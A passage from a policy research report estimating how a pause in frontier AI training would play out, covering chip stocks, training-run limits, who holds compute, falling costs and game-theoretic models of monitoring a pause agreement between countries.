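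The formula also assumes that a developer can keep its hardware up to date. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* put the limit on a run's length at 1.2 years for developers that could upgrade their chips during the run and at less than three months for those that could not. That analysis assumed rising budgets, which give developers a reason to wait until they can afford more chips. Epoch AI now thinks developers could add new chips to a run already under way, so it no longer includes the effect of rising budgets.

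Training runs rarely exceed six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumed two to nine months for future runs. If run lengths had kept growing at their historical rate, they would have reached the 8.6-month limit around May 2027. Nearly all of a three- or five-year pause would come after that date, so longer runs would have added little growth in those years even without a pause. In the projections, longer runs multiply training compute once, by a factor of perhaps two or three.

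### Using the chips at once

A developer might not be able to carry out its feasible run as soon as the rules allow, and how quickly it could start would depend partly on what its chips had been doing. If experiments had continued during the pause, it could begin with its research chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so a company like it could put about half its chips into one run without turning customers away. But it would have to halt its experiments for several months, just when they would be most useful for planning the run.

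If a rule reserved all compute for outside customers, the developer would have no research chips to move into training. It could cut back its service, or keep its customers and put new deliveries into training. After three years of flat spending, deliveries over the following year would equal about 57% of the existing stock. A developer whose own purchases kept pace could gather new chips equal to half its old capacity in ten or eleven months. With flat production, this would take more than two years.

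The chips also need fast connections. The three-year projection requires 8 million H100-equivalents at a single site, more than twice what Meta's Hyperion is due to have in January 2028. Developers might link several sites instead. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart could share a run drawing 10 gigawatts, although it predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first. Microsoft, Google and others were already building interconnected gigawatt-scale sites by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A pause of several years would give them time to finish the links, but they would have less reason to pay for them if the sites only served customers, which seldom requires distant sites to work together on one task.

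Adding chips to a run also increases the data they must exchange. The original Transformer in 2017 needed eight chips for 12 hours, and Llama 3.1's largest version needed about 16,000 for around two months. The three-year projection would need about 1.3 million chips, even if each were six times as fast as an H100, as Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin to be. Epoch AI treats data movement as a potential bottleneck for runs beyond about 10²⁸ FLOP, and the projected run is nearly three times that size. If waiting for data cut utilization from 40% to 20%, the run would be half as large.

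Training data could become a limit at about the same scale. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that all available text, images, audio and video come to between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The projected run after three years of flat spending is within the low estimate. After five years of flat spending, the run would slightly exceed that estimate, and after five years on the trend path it would exceed it about ninefold. But the range covers more than three orders of magnitude, so data might not be a limit at all. Developers could also create more data during the pause, though filtering out poor material would leave them with less.

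Lack of recent experience is probably a more serious obstacle. Developers usually test their methods in smaller runs before a large one, and Transformer quotes an Anthropic researcher who calls such tests essential. Grok 4 illustrates the risk of scaling up without the right methods. Its developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models like GPT-5, and some suspected that it lacked other developers' training improvements.

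A developer could reduce the risk by scaling up in steps. Before a training run 55 times as large as Grok 4's, it might do one seven or eight times as large. If each run took 100 days and the developer spent four or five months studying the first before starting the second, the larger model would be ready about a year after the pause ended. By then the developer would have more chips and better methods, so the final run might be larger than projected.

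### Between full catch-up and no catch-up

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the AI Impacts analysis, expects an outcome between its two simple models, full catch-up and no catch-up. The projections give a rough estimate of where in that range it would fall. Without a pause, fivefold growth in training compute and tenfold software progress would multiply effective compute by 50 each year. At that rate, a 140-fold gain over three years equals about 1.3 years of uninterrupted progress, and a 3,100-fold gain over five years equals about two.

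On these figures, developers could recover roughly 40% of the lost progress soon after a long pause. For a three-year pause, the share ranges from about 17%, with flat production and slow software progress, to about 83%, with construction on trend and fast software progress. If progress would have slowed even without a pause, developers would have less to catch up on and would recover a larger share.

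Stein-Perlman gives two main reasons to doubt a full return to the old curve. The first is that developers gain experience from each large run, which the projections leave out. The second is that AI progress leads to more progress, because new models bring in revenue and investment, provide research tools, attract researchers and generate useful data. A pause would weaken all of these effects, so developers would end it with less money, fewer staff and fewer ideas than they would otherwise have had. The flat-spending path already includes lost investment, and the middle rate of software progress already allows for slower research, so deducting these effects again would count them twice.

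Some feedback would instead slow progress. Stein-Perlman points out that frightening capabilities could lead governments or companies to restrict AI, so progress might not have stayed on the old curve even without a pause. He thinks the effects that speed up progress are stronger.

He also asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had done a training run of the same size in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, methods and experience matter a great deal, and a pause that held them back would leave a lasting delay no matter how many chips had piled up. If it would have been nearly as good, compute matters most, and a large stock of chips would let developers catch up quickly. The projections depend heavily on software progress, which suggests that the 2018 model would have been much weaker, provided the high estimates of past progress are right.

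Stein-Perlman doubts that developers would make up for a cap on training by finding better algorithms. He argues that researchers who work on scaling cannot easily switch to algorithms, and that leading companies have enough money for algorithms research and had no obvious reason to neglect it before. He is unsure about this, and he wrote before developers had shown how much better data and post-training could improve models. Still, his argument is a reason not to assume that software would progress faster during a pause than before it.

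The size of the first training runs after a pause also depends on how the pause ends. The limit would end all at once if the rule expired on a fixed date, the government repealed it after a rival's breakthrough, or a court struck it down. Stein-Perlman suggests raising the ceiling gradually instead. If it started at the size of Grok 4's run and rose fivefold a year, developers would have to wait about two and a half years to do a run 55 times as large, even if they had the chips on the first day.

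## Who would hold the compute and how many could use it

After three years of flat spending, the largest feasible run would occupy about 8 million H100-equivalents. The number of developers that could gather that many chips depends on how the stock is distributed among companies and countries. Counting owners alone would give a poor estimate, because the companies that own most AI chips often don't train frontier models on them.

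### Owning chips, renting them and filling one run

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It assigned the chips in its sales estimates to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' reports and press coverage. Its records for earlier years have more gaps, so better coverage may explain part of the rise. Epoch AI also found that Google owned the most compute because of its own TPU chips.

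In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the database behind these figures, a rented chip counts toward the cloud company that provides it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a list of owners almost leaves them out. In September 2026 Epoch AI published separate estimates of how much compute the five largest AI developers use, for research, training and customers together:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of compute in operation |
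|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to computing power using the specifications of the chips OpenAI was probably running. OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives a similar result. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between AI research, cloud customers and advertising.

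The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the time, which gives the five developers a combined share of 38%. With the lower estimate of 12 million, their share is 51%. Neither figure includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. According to Epoch AI, those chips could add roughly 25% to each developer's total.

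A developer can rarely put all the compute it rents into a single run. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at one campus in Indiana. The rest of its compute was at other sites and included Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and more Trainium chips. To use all of it in one run, Anthropic would have had to combine different kinds of chips across distant sites.

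Even so, each of the five was using more than four times the compute needed to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days. Only four of them could have done a run that needed 5% of the world's operating compute, or 800,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI would have had to commit 46% of its compute to that run, and Meta's lab 80%.

Renting also lets capacity pass quickly from one user to another. xAI, for example, rented the whole Colossus 1 site to Anthropic, another frontier developer. A company or government that wanted to attempt a large run after a pause might also be able to rent the compute, if it could find an owner with spare chips.

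### How countries divide the stock

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates that about 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and roughly 18% in all other countries. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so Epoch AI could estimate these shares from customs records of where the chips went next.

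The American share has been rising. Epoch AI put it at 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). According to the same report, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

Other methods give similar results for the United States but more varied ones for China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which surveyed large computing clusters, put the American share at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%. It also noted that many clusters are available remotely, so a country's companies may use chips located elsewhere. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (not Dean's forecast of the same name) put China's share at about 11%, measured by electrical power.

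Smuggling makes China's share of compute more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled. If the customs method missed all of these chips, adding the median estimate would raise China's share from about 10% to about 13%.

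The gap between the two countries is wider at single sites. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centers in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the campus's capacity from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the buildings and calculated how much heat these could remove, which indicates how much power the computers can draw. The four buildings with dense cooling had a total estimated capacity of 286 megawatts. They then estimated which chips each building contained from Huawei's chip sales four months before it opened.

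Cottier and Bye concluded that the three operating buildings at Horinger held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or closer to 5% if Colossus 2 has the 1.5 million H100-equivalents listed in Epoch AI's data center records. After a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

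But Horinger could support a training run close in size to Grok 4, the largest known. At 40% utilization, its chips could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, more than half of Grok 4's total, and could reach that total in about six months. Huawei's chips might not sustain that utilization in a large run. Still, a country could come close to the pre-pause record at any one of its best sites, even if those sites have less than a tenth of the leader's capacity.

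Forecasts of China's future share of AI compute differ. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of the world total will rise to about 15% by 2031. Both could be right if China imported or smuggled many more chips, but a pause under the current export controls would probably widen the American lead in hardware.

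### Whether a pause would spread capacity or concentrate it

So far the largest buyers' share of the world's AI compute has been growing. OpenAI's compute, for example, has grown faster than the world's stock. Dean expected the largest two or three developers to each have 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, compared with OpenAI's 11% at the end of 2025.

A pause that still let companies serve customers might not reverse this, since OpenAI and Anthropic have the revenue and the contracts to keep adding chips. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic agreed to multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. If investors lost interest in AI, developers that depended on new funding would have to cut their chip orders first. Total compute would grow more slowly, and the strongest companies could take a larger share of it.

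Governments could also concentrate compute, for example by seizing the sites where a treaty had gathered chips for inspection. Forethought suggests another measure that would favor those who hold a lot of compute. If researchers focused on methods that work only at large scale, a secret project with few chips would gain little from stealing those methods.

There are also reasons to expect capacity to spread. If weaker companies caught up while frontier models stood still, customers who switched to them would help pay for their chips. Cloud companies would also have a reason to rent chips to them, especially if the leaders needed fewer for research.

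Published methods would help newcomers even more. In Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, governments make all AI research public and allow dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier. Forethought objects that China would then catch up in algorithms as well as in compute. Under a cap on training-run size alone, companies could keep their methods secret, and newcomers would have to rediscover them, hire people who knew them or distill the leaders' models.

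More countries would also have data centers that could host a large training run. The Europe 2031 forecast lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, about 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia and at least 3 gigawatts in India. Some of these may never be built as planned, and American developers may use those that are, as OpenAI plans to do in the Emirates.

There is better evidence for compute concentrating in a few companies than for it spreading to many, because records of who bought and used chips show concentration. But those records come from a race to build larger models, which a pause would interrupt. The case for spread depends mostly on prices continuing to fall and methods continuing to improve. Both could happen together, with a few companies holding most of the chips while many others acquire enough to match the models the leaders built before the pause.

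### Counting models above a fixed size

One way to estimate the number of capable developers is to forecast how many AI models will exceed a given amount of training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 released models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. This is the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra requirements.

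Kumar and Manning started from the total compute used for AI and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute among known models from 2017 to 2023 and Dean's forecast of 3.4-fold growth, which they weighted three times as heavily. For 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40% of the total to training released models, and for 2027 and 2028 they assigned 30%, leaving the rest for experiments and serving customers.

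They then divided the training compute among runs of different sizes. In the past, each tenfold step up in size received about ten times as much compute, so about 90% of the total went to runs within a factor of ten of the year's largest. For the largest run itself, they drew a share between 5% and 50%. A computer program filled each size class with randomly chosen runs until it had used up the compute for that class. Kumar and Manning repeated the process 1,000 times to get a median and a 90% range:

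| Training compute above | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 0 | 0 | 3 (0–8) |

The forecast has held up against the few counts available. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 through 2023, every actual count fell within the 90% range. For the end of 2024, the method gave 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24. By mid-April 2025, Epoch AI had found about 30. At that pace, there would have been about 45 by the end of the year, which matches the forecast's median. No model was publicly known to have passed 10²⁷ FLOP by the second half of 2026. The forecast's median was two, but zero is within its range.

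Later counts are harder to trust because developers often keep their training compute secret. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) argue in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that AI companies already track these figures and should have to publish them. Without such a rule, a low count could mean that few developers had trained large models or that many had stopped reporting them. Kumar and Manning's medians are also probably too low, because their database of notable models misses some less prominent ones.

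One company may release several models, so counting models can overstate the number of developers. Kumar and Manning's figure for the largest run's share of training compute gives a rough upper limit on how many developers can work at that scale. If the largest run takes half of all training compute, the limit is two developers, and if it takes 5%, the limit is 20. The largest known model took 46% of the total in 2020, 15% in 2022 and about 10% in 2024, so the limit rose from about two developers to about ten. These shares depend on which models the database includes, but they suggest that several companies can keep up with the frontier even as chip ownership becomes more concentrated.

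A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes only about 2,900 H100-equivalents for 100 days, and the world's stock of chips at the end of 2026 could support thousands of such runs at once. The forecast count stays in the hundreds because few organizations have the staff, the money or a reason to train their own large model.

A pause, which Kumar and Manning did not consider, would change their forecast. A cap at the size of Grok 4's run would keep the lower rows of the table at zero, but developers could use the compute they saved for more runs just below the cap. A single run of 10²⁸ FLOP uses as much compute as 20 runs of Grok 4's size. If spending stayed flat, however, the world's compute would grow only 5.3-fold in three years, which would take about 14 months at the rate Kumar and Manning assumed. The number of large models might then rise more slowly than they forecast, even though the rule would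 allow smaller developers to train models below the cap.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Counting models by training FLOP misses software progress, but tracking the cost of reaching a fixed capability captures it. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion when a pause begins. If software progress cuts the compute needed to a third each year, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, the cost of matching that run falls by a factor of 4.2 (3 × 1.4) annually, to about $240 million after one year. If software improves only 1.5 times a year, the cost falls by a factor of 2.1, to about $480 million after one year.

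> cost after *n* years = $1 billion ÷ (yearly factor)ⁿ

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2× | $240 million | $13 million | $0.8 million |
| 2.1× | $480 million | $110 million | $25 million |

The hardware factor of 1.4 is between the historical improvement of about 30% a year that Epoch AI used in May 2026 and its estimate of 49% since 2023. Costs could fall faster than in either row for a developer that relied on distillation, and more slowly if the leading developers kept their best methods secret.

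These sums cover only the final run. By Denain and Wu's figures, the whole effort, including experiments, costs roughly four to ten times as much. A newcomer following a published recipe could skip many of the experiments but would still have to pay staff and prepare data.

At the start of the pause, the largest companies can afford a $1 billion run, but most others cannot. Anthropic spends that much on compute in about nine days. Many governments could also afford $1 billion, but a government without an experienced developer to rely on would also have to pay for the experiments, which could bring the total to $4–10 billion. Perhaps ten to twenty companies and governments could both afford this and assemble a team to do it.

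After a few years, much smaller companies could afford a run. MiniMax spent $142 million on research and training compute in the first nine months of 2025. That would not have covered a $240 million run, but a $110 million run would have taken most of it and a $13 million run less than a tenth. Dozens of companies and most large countries could afford a run at $110 million to $240 million. At $13 million to $25 million, hundreds probably could, and at $0.8 million, university departments and small start-ups could too. No survey supports these counts, and many of those able to pay would have no reason to.

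Falling costs also make it easier for newcomers to start a run. A run that cost $1 billion at the start of the pause would cost less than $30 million after about two and a half years at the faster rate, or nearly five years at the slower one. A newcomer could rent the chips for a run of that size and begin almost at once.

Export controls would also matter less. After three years of software progress at the middle rate, matching Grok 4's result would take about 5,400 H100-equivalents running for 100 days. The median estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025 is more than 100 times that number.

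Some groups would not need to train a model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If a pause allowed developers to keep releasing models like this, people could get close to the old frontier by paying only to run one.

### Many at the old frontier, few at the new one

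Cheaper computing reduces the cost of matching an old result but not necessarily the cost of the largest run, because leading developers use their savings to do larger runs. Suppose the $1 billion run was the largest feasible when the pause began. After three years of flat spending, a developer with the same share of the world's chips could do a run 5.3 times as large. That run would cost about $1.9 billion at the hardware rate in the example, while matching the old frontier would cost $13 million.

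| Time since the pause began | Cost of matching the old frontier | Cost of the new largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Three years | $13 million | $1.9 billion |
| Five years | $0.8 million | $2.4 billion |

After three years, the difference in cost is about 140 times, the same as the growth in effective compute over the period. A faster build-up therefore makes the old frontier cheaper to reach, but also moves the new frontier further ahead of anyone who has only just reached the old one.

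Getting access to a large enough system is harder than paying for the run. The $1.9 billion covers 100 days of use, but somebody must first build the system. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that, if trends continued, the leading system of 2030 would cost about $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Few companies could finance such a system, and a developer renting one would need nearly all of it for months.

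The number of chips in the world also limits how many developers could attempt the largest run at once. If each run needs 2.8% of the world's chips, as in the three-year projection, there are enough for at most 35 runs, even if developers shared the chips equally and stopped all other work. If each run needs 5% to 8%, the share OpenAI could have gathered with half its chips, there are enough for 12 to 20. The real number would probably be a handful, because five companies own 71% of the compute and use much of it for their own services.

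Kumar and Manning's forecast has the same pattern without a pause. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2028, the median number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP grows sevenfold. The median number of models released each year with training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run stays between 14 and 16 from 2025 onward. The 90% range for that number is wide, from 6 to 35, but shows no clear growth.

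Some holders would be able to far exceed the old training record but not match the largest feasible run. After three years of flat spending, a country with 1% of the world's stock would have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice as many as Colossus 2 has now. If it could use them all in one 100-day run, it could reach about 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the size of Grok 4's run but about a third of the largest feasible one. Several countries could be in this position, so many more countries may be able to far exceed the old record than to compete for the new one.

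### Plan A's division of compute in 2040

Plan A gives one picture of how widely compute could spread during a long slowdown. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who wrote the scenario, call it a recommendation and not a prediction. Forethought reports the shares of world compute in it, which differ sharply from both the current division and the forecast for 2031 without a pause:

| | United States | China | All others |
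|---|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Europe 2031 forecast for 2031 | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| Plan A before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Plan A in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |

The American share of the world's compute falls by more than half, but Forethought estimates that the world total rises about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040. The United States would therefore have more than 4,000 times as much compute as before the deal. China's compute would grow about 25,000-fold, and that of all other countries combined about 37,500-fold. A country with 1% of the world's compute in 2040 would have about 100 times as much as the whole world had in 2030.

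In the scenario, these shares result partly from the passage of time and partly from governments choosing to cooperate so that other countries can catch up. If a pause limited only training runs, the market and export controls would determine who buys chips. The Europe 2031 forecast, in which the American share barely changes, is a better guide to that case, at least for the first few years.

A country in Plan A also could not freely use its share. The United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within reach of China, and its chips stop working if China stops sending them coded messages. China puts its data centers in Canada under the same arrangement. Each country also keeps some chips in storage outside this system, in the proportions that existed before the deal. If the two sides destroyed each other's data centers, the United States would go from having less than twice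 as much compute as China to having ten times as much.

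## Formal models and scenarios of a pause and restart

More chips allow both a larger training run and faster research. The projections in the earlier sections estimate the size of the first run after a pause. Formal models and scenarios address how fast AI would improve once research resumed, and how soon a country that secretly broke an agreement could overtake one that kept it.

### Turning compute into speed

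Li Gan's two papers share one equation for a developer's rate of progress. Gan set it out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which first appeared in October 2026:

> speed = research productivity × (research compute)^0.5

Research compute is the compute a developer uses to make models more capable. Because the exponent is 0.5, a developer needs four times as much of it to progress twice as fast. Research productivity rises as models improve, because AI systems do more of the research.

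The equation covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A developer moving at full speed takes about 15 months to make the first half of this progress and 3 months to make the second half.

Gan presents the numbers as an illustration and did not estimate them from data:

| Assumption | Value | Origin |
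|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | Doubles every six months, with or without a pause | Gan's choice |
| Exponent on research compute | 0.5 | Gan's choice |
| Research productivity | Rises tenfold over the period | Gan's choice |
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Distance between follower and leader | 6 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Time a follower needs to catch a halted leader | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |

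Doubling every six months is fourfold growth a year. The world's stock of compute grew more slowly than that in 2025, although Anthropic's spending on compute has grown that fast. The 18 months are also uncertain. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model have medians of 9 to 18 months for the same stretch, but Gan notes that their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

### Why a developer would resume faster than it stopped

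In the October paper, the compute that builds up during a pause lets a developer move through the remaining levels of capability faster than it would have without the pause. All of the speed-up comes from chips, because capability research stops during the pause.

The size of the effect follows from the equation. Suppose the pause comes at the start of the period and the developer's compute grows by a factor of *M* before it ends. Research then starts √*M* times as fast as it would have originally, with the same distance still to cover. If compute goes on doubling every six months after the restart, the time left is:

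> months from restart to the end of the period = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ √M)

Without a pause, the square root of research compute doubles every year, so it grows from 1 to 2.83 in 18 months, an increase of 1.83. With no growth during the pause, *M* is 1 and the formula gives the original 18 months. After a one-year pause, *M* is 4 and the developer needs another 11 months or so, which means it finishes about 5 months late despite stopping for 12. Gan points out that the first milestone after the restart still arrives 12 months late, and later milestones are delayed less.

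For longer pauses, fourfold growth a year gives far more compute than the hardware paths in this report. After five years, compute would be about 1,000 times its starting level, compared with 13 times if spending stayed flat. The table puts both into the formula, assuming that the developer keeps a constant share of the world's stock during the pause. It gives the number of months from the restart to the end of the period:

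| Length of pause | Gan's compute growth | Construction on trend | Flat spending | Flat production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 15.5 |
| Three years | 3.6 | 6.5 | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| Five years | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.2 | 11.6 |

Progress after the restart is faster in every case, but how much faster depends heavily on how many chips arrived during the pause. After three years of flat spending, the developer would recover about 8 of the 36 lost months, or 22%. The recovery is roughly 40% in the direct projections, which also include software progress during the pause.

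The shortest times in the table are not credible because the equation sets no minimum time for training. One month is less than the 100 days that a single large training run might take. Whitfill and colleagues make the same point about their own model, noting that training alone must cause some delay between obtaining compute and having a finished AI model.

The two models also differ on how long the burst would last. In Gan's equation, speed depends on the amount of research compute, so a large stock would sustain fast progress even if it stopped growing. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, progress would fade once compute stopped growing. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, a developer would finish later than Gan's equation predicts, at least on the paths where chip deliveries stayed slow after the restart.

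### How soon a follower could catch up

*Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's paper of November 2026, applies the same reasoning to two countries that agree to pause. One is six months behind. It may secretly resume its research while the leader keeps to the agreement, and its progress then has two sources:

> follower's speed = own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap each month

The percentage represents learning from the leader's methods, which provides 81% of the follower's progress at first. As the gap closes, there is less to learn, and the follower depends more on its own research, which is about 13% as fast as the leader's when the two are equally capable. The follower therefore takes 12 months to catch a leader that is six months ahead.

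If both countries comply, the gap in capability stays the same. Compute keeps growing, however, so a secret program that begins later does its own research faster:

| Months of compliance before the secret program begins | Months needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

Continuing the calculation with Gan's parameters gives about 3.5 months after three years and 1.1 months after five. The leader would have less and less time to notice the violation and respond, even though tests of both countries' official models would show no change.

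Gan then asks how long both countries would be willing to pay for monitoring. A mutual pause is worth more to each of them than a race, and that difference is the most either would spend on it. The shorter the catch-up time, the more monitoring it takes to deter a secret program. With Gan's values, the two limits on monitoring, measured in expected findings per month, are:

> needed to deter = 0.383 ÷ catch-up time in months
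>
> most that both countries would pay for = 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056

The 0.383 measures the temptation to break the agreement, the 1.5 is each country's gain from cooperating, and the 27 is the cost of monitoring. The limits meet at a catch-up time of 6.9 months, which the follower reaches after 18.9 months of compliance. Until then, cooperation is supportable, meaning neither country would do better by refusing the agreement or secretly breaking it. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would be supportable through month 31.8. After that, too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a secret program to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

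Deterrence in this sense is weak, because it requires only that cheating be no better than complying on average, and a roughly 32% chance of timely detection is enough for that. A government that cheated at that level of monitoring would succeed about two times in three. A government that wanted better odds against a breakout would have to pay for more monitoring, and the date would come sooner.

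Restating the dates as growth in compute makes them easier to apply to other pauses. In Gan's model, compute grows about ninefold by month 18.9. The world's stock would take about two years and four months to grow that much if construction stayed on trend, and just over four years if spending stayed flat. If production stayed flat, the stock would not grow ninefold within five years. These conversions are rough, since slower growth would also slow the follower while it was catching up. The relevant compute is the follower's, so if the follower were China, export controls that slowed its purchases would give the leader more time.

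### Which results depend on the calibration

Gan reran the agreement model with many of its inputs changed, usually one at a time:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
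| The period lasts 36 months at full speed | 19.1 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never supportable |
| A secret program by the leader also speeds up as compute grows | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race instead of half | 2.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |

The result hardly depends on the length of the period, so the wide disagreement over how long AI-driven progress would take barely affects it. It depends heavily on monitoring overhead and compute growth. The test with faster compute growth also covers a higher exponent, because the equations depend only on the product of the exponent and the growth rate. An exponent of 1 with compute doubling every six months would give the same 10.9 months.

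The catch-up time gets shorter during the pause in every version where the leader has time to respond. This result requires only that the follower's compute keeps growing and that more compute speeds up its research. The date at which cooperation fails has much weaker support, because it also depends on how much governments value survival and strategic control, and Gan says that no evidence guides those values. When Gan replaced the assumed risks of catastrophe with the much higher ones from the paper's own simulations, cooperation was supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by joining such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be credible.

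The model also treats any loss of the lead as a serious defeat. If the follower breaks the agreement on the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower overtakes the paused leader. The leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it restarts. The follower would therefore gain from cheating only if it could use its temporary lead, for example to force concessions.

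Both papers assume a fixed growth rate for compute, so neither provides evidence of how large a build-up would be. Gan acknowledges that slowing AI could change the incentive to invest.

### Plan A's compute path

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the scenario, the world's compute stock grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040.

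Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, used this path to estimate how fast AI would improve if the deal collapsed. Three years of growth at 0.7 orders of magnitude per year add 2.1, so the stock is about 100 times its 2030 level by the start of 2033. One more year at 0.7 and six at 0.2 add another 1.9, bringing the stock to about 10,000 times its 2030 level by 2040. If growth in those last six years were 0.1 or 0.3 per year instead, the total would be about 2,500 or 40,000 times.

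Davidson then used the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times more compute makes AI-driven progress about five times as fast. Two tenfold increases would make it 25 times as fast (5²), and four would make it about 600 times as fast (5⁴ = 625). Progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

A fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute corresponds to an exponent of 0.7 in Gan's equation. Gan's own exponent of 0.5 gives speed-ups of 10 and 100 times. The table adds an exponent of 0.3 for comparison:

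| Exponent | Speed-up per tenfold increase | Speed-up in 2033 | Speed-up in 2040 | Time for a year's progress in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2× | 4× | 16× | 23 days |
| 0.5 (Gan) | 3.2× | 10× | 100× | 4 days |
| 0.7 (Davidson) | 5× | 25× | 625× | 14 hours |

A difference of 0.2 in the exponent changes the estimate for 2040 by a factor of six. Gan assumed the lower value, and the higher one is the AI Futures Project's judgment about AI systems that do not exist yet, so neither value is settled.

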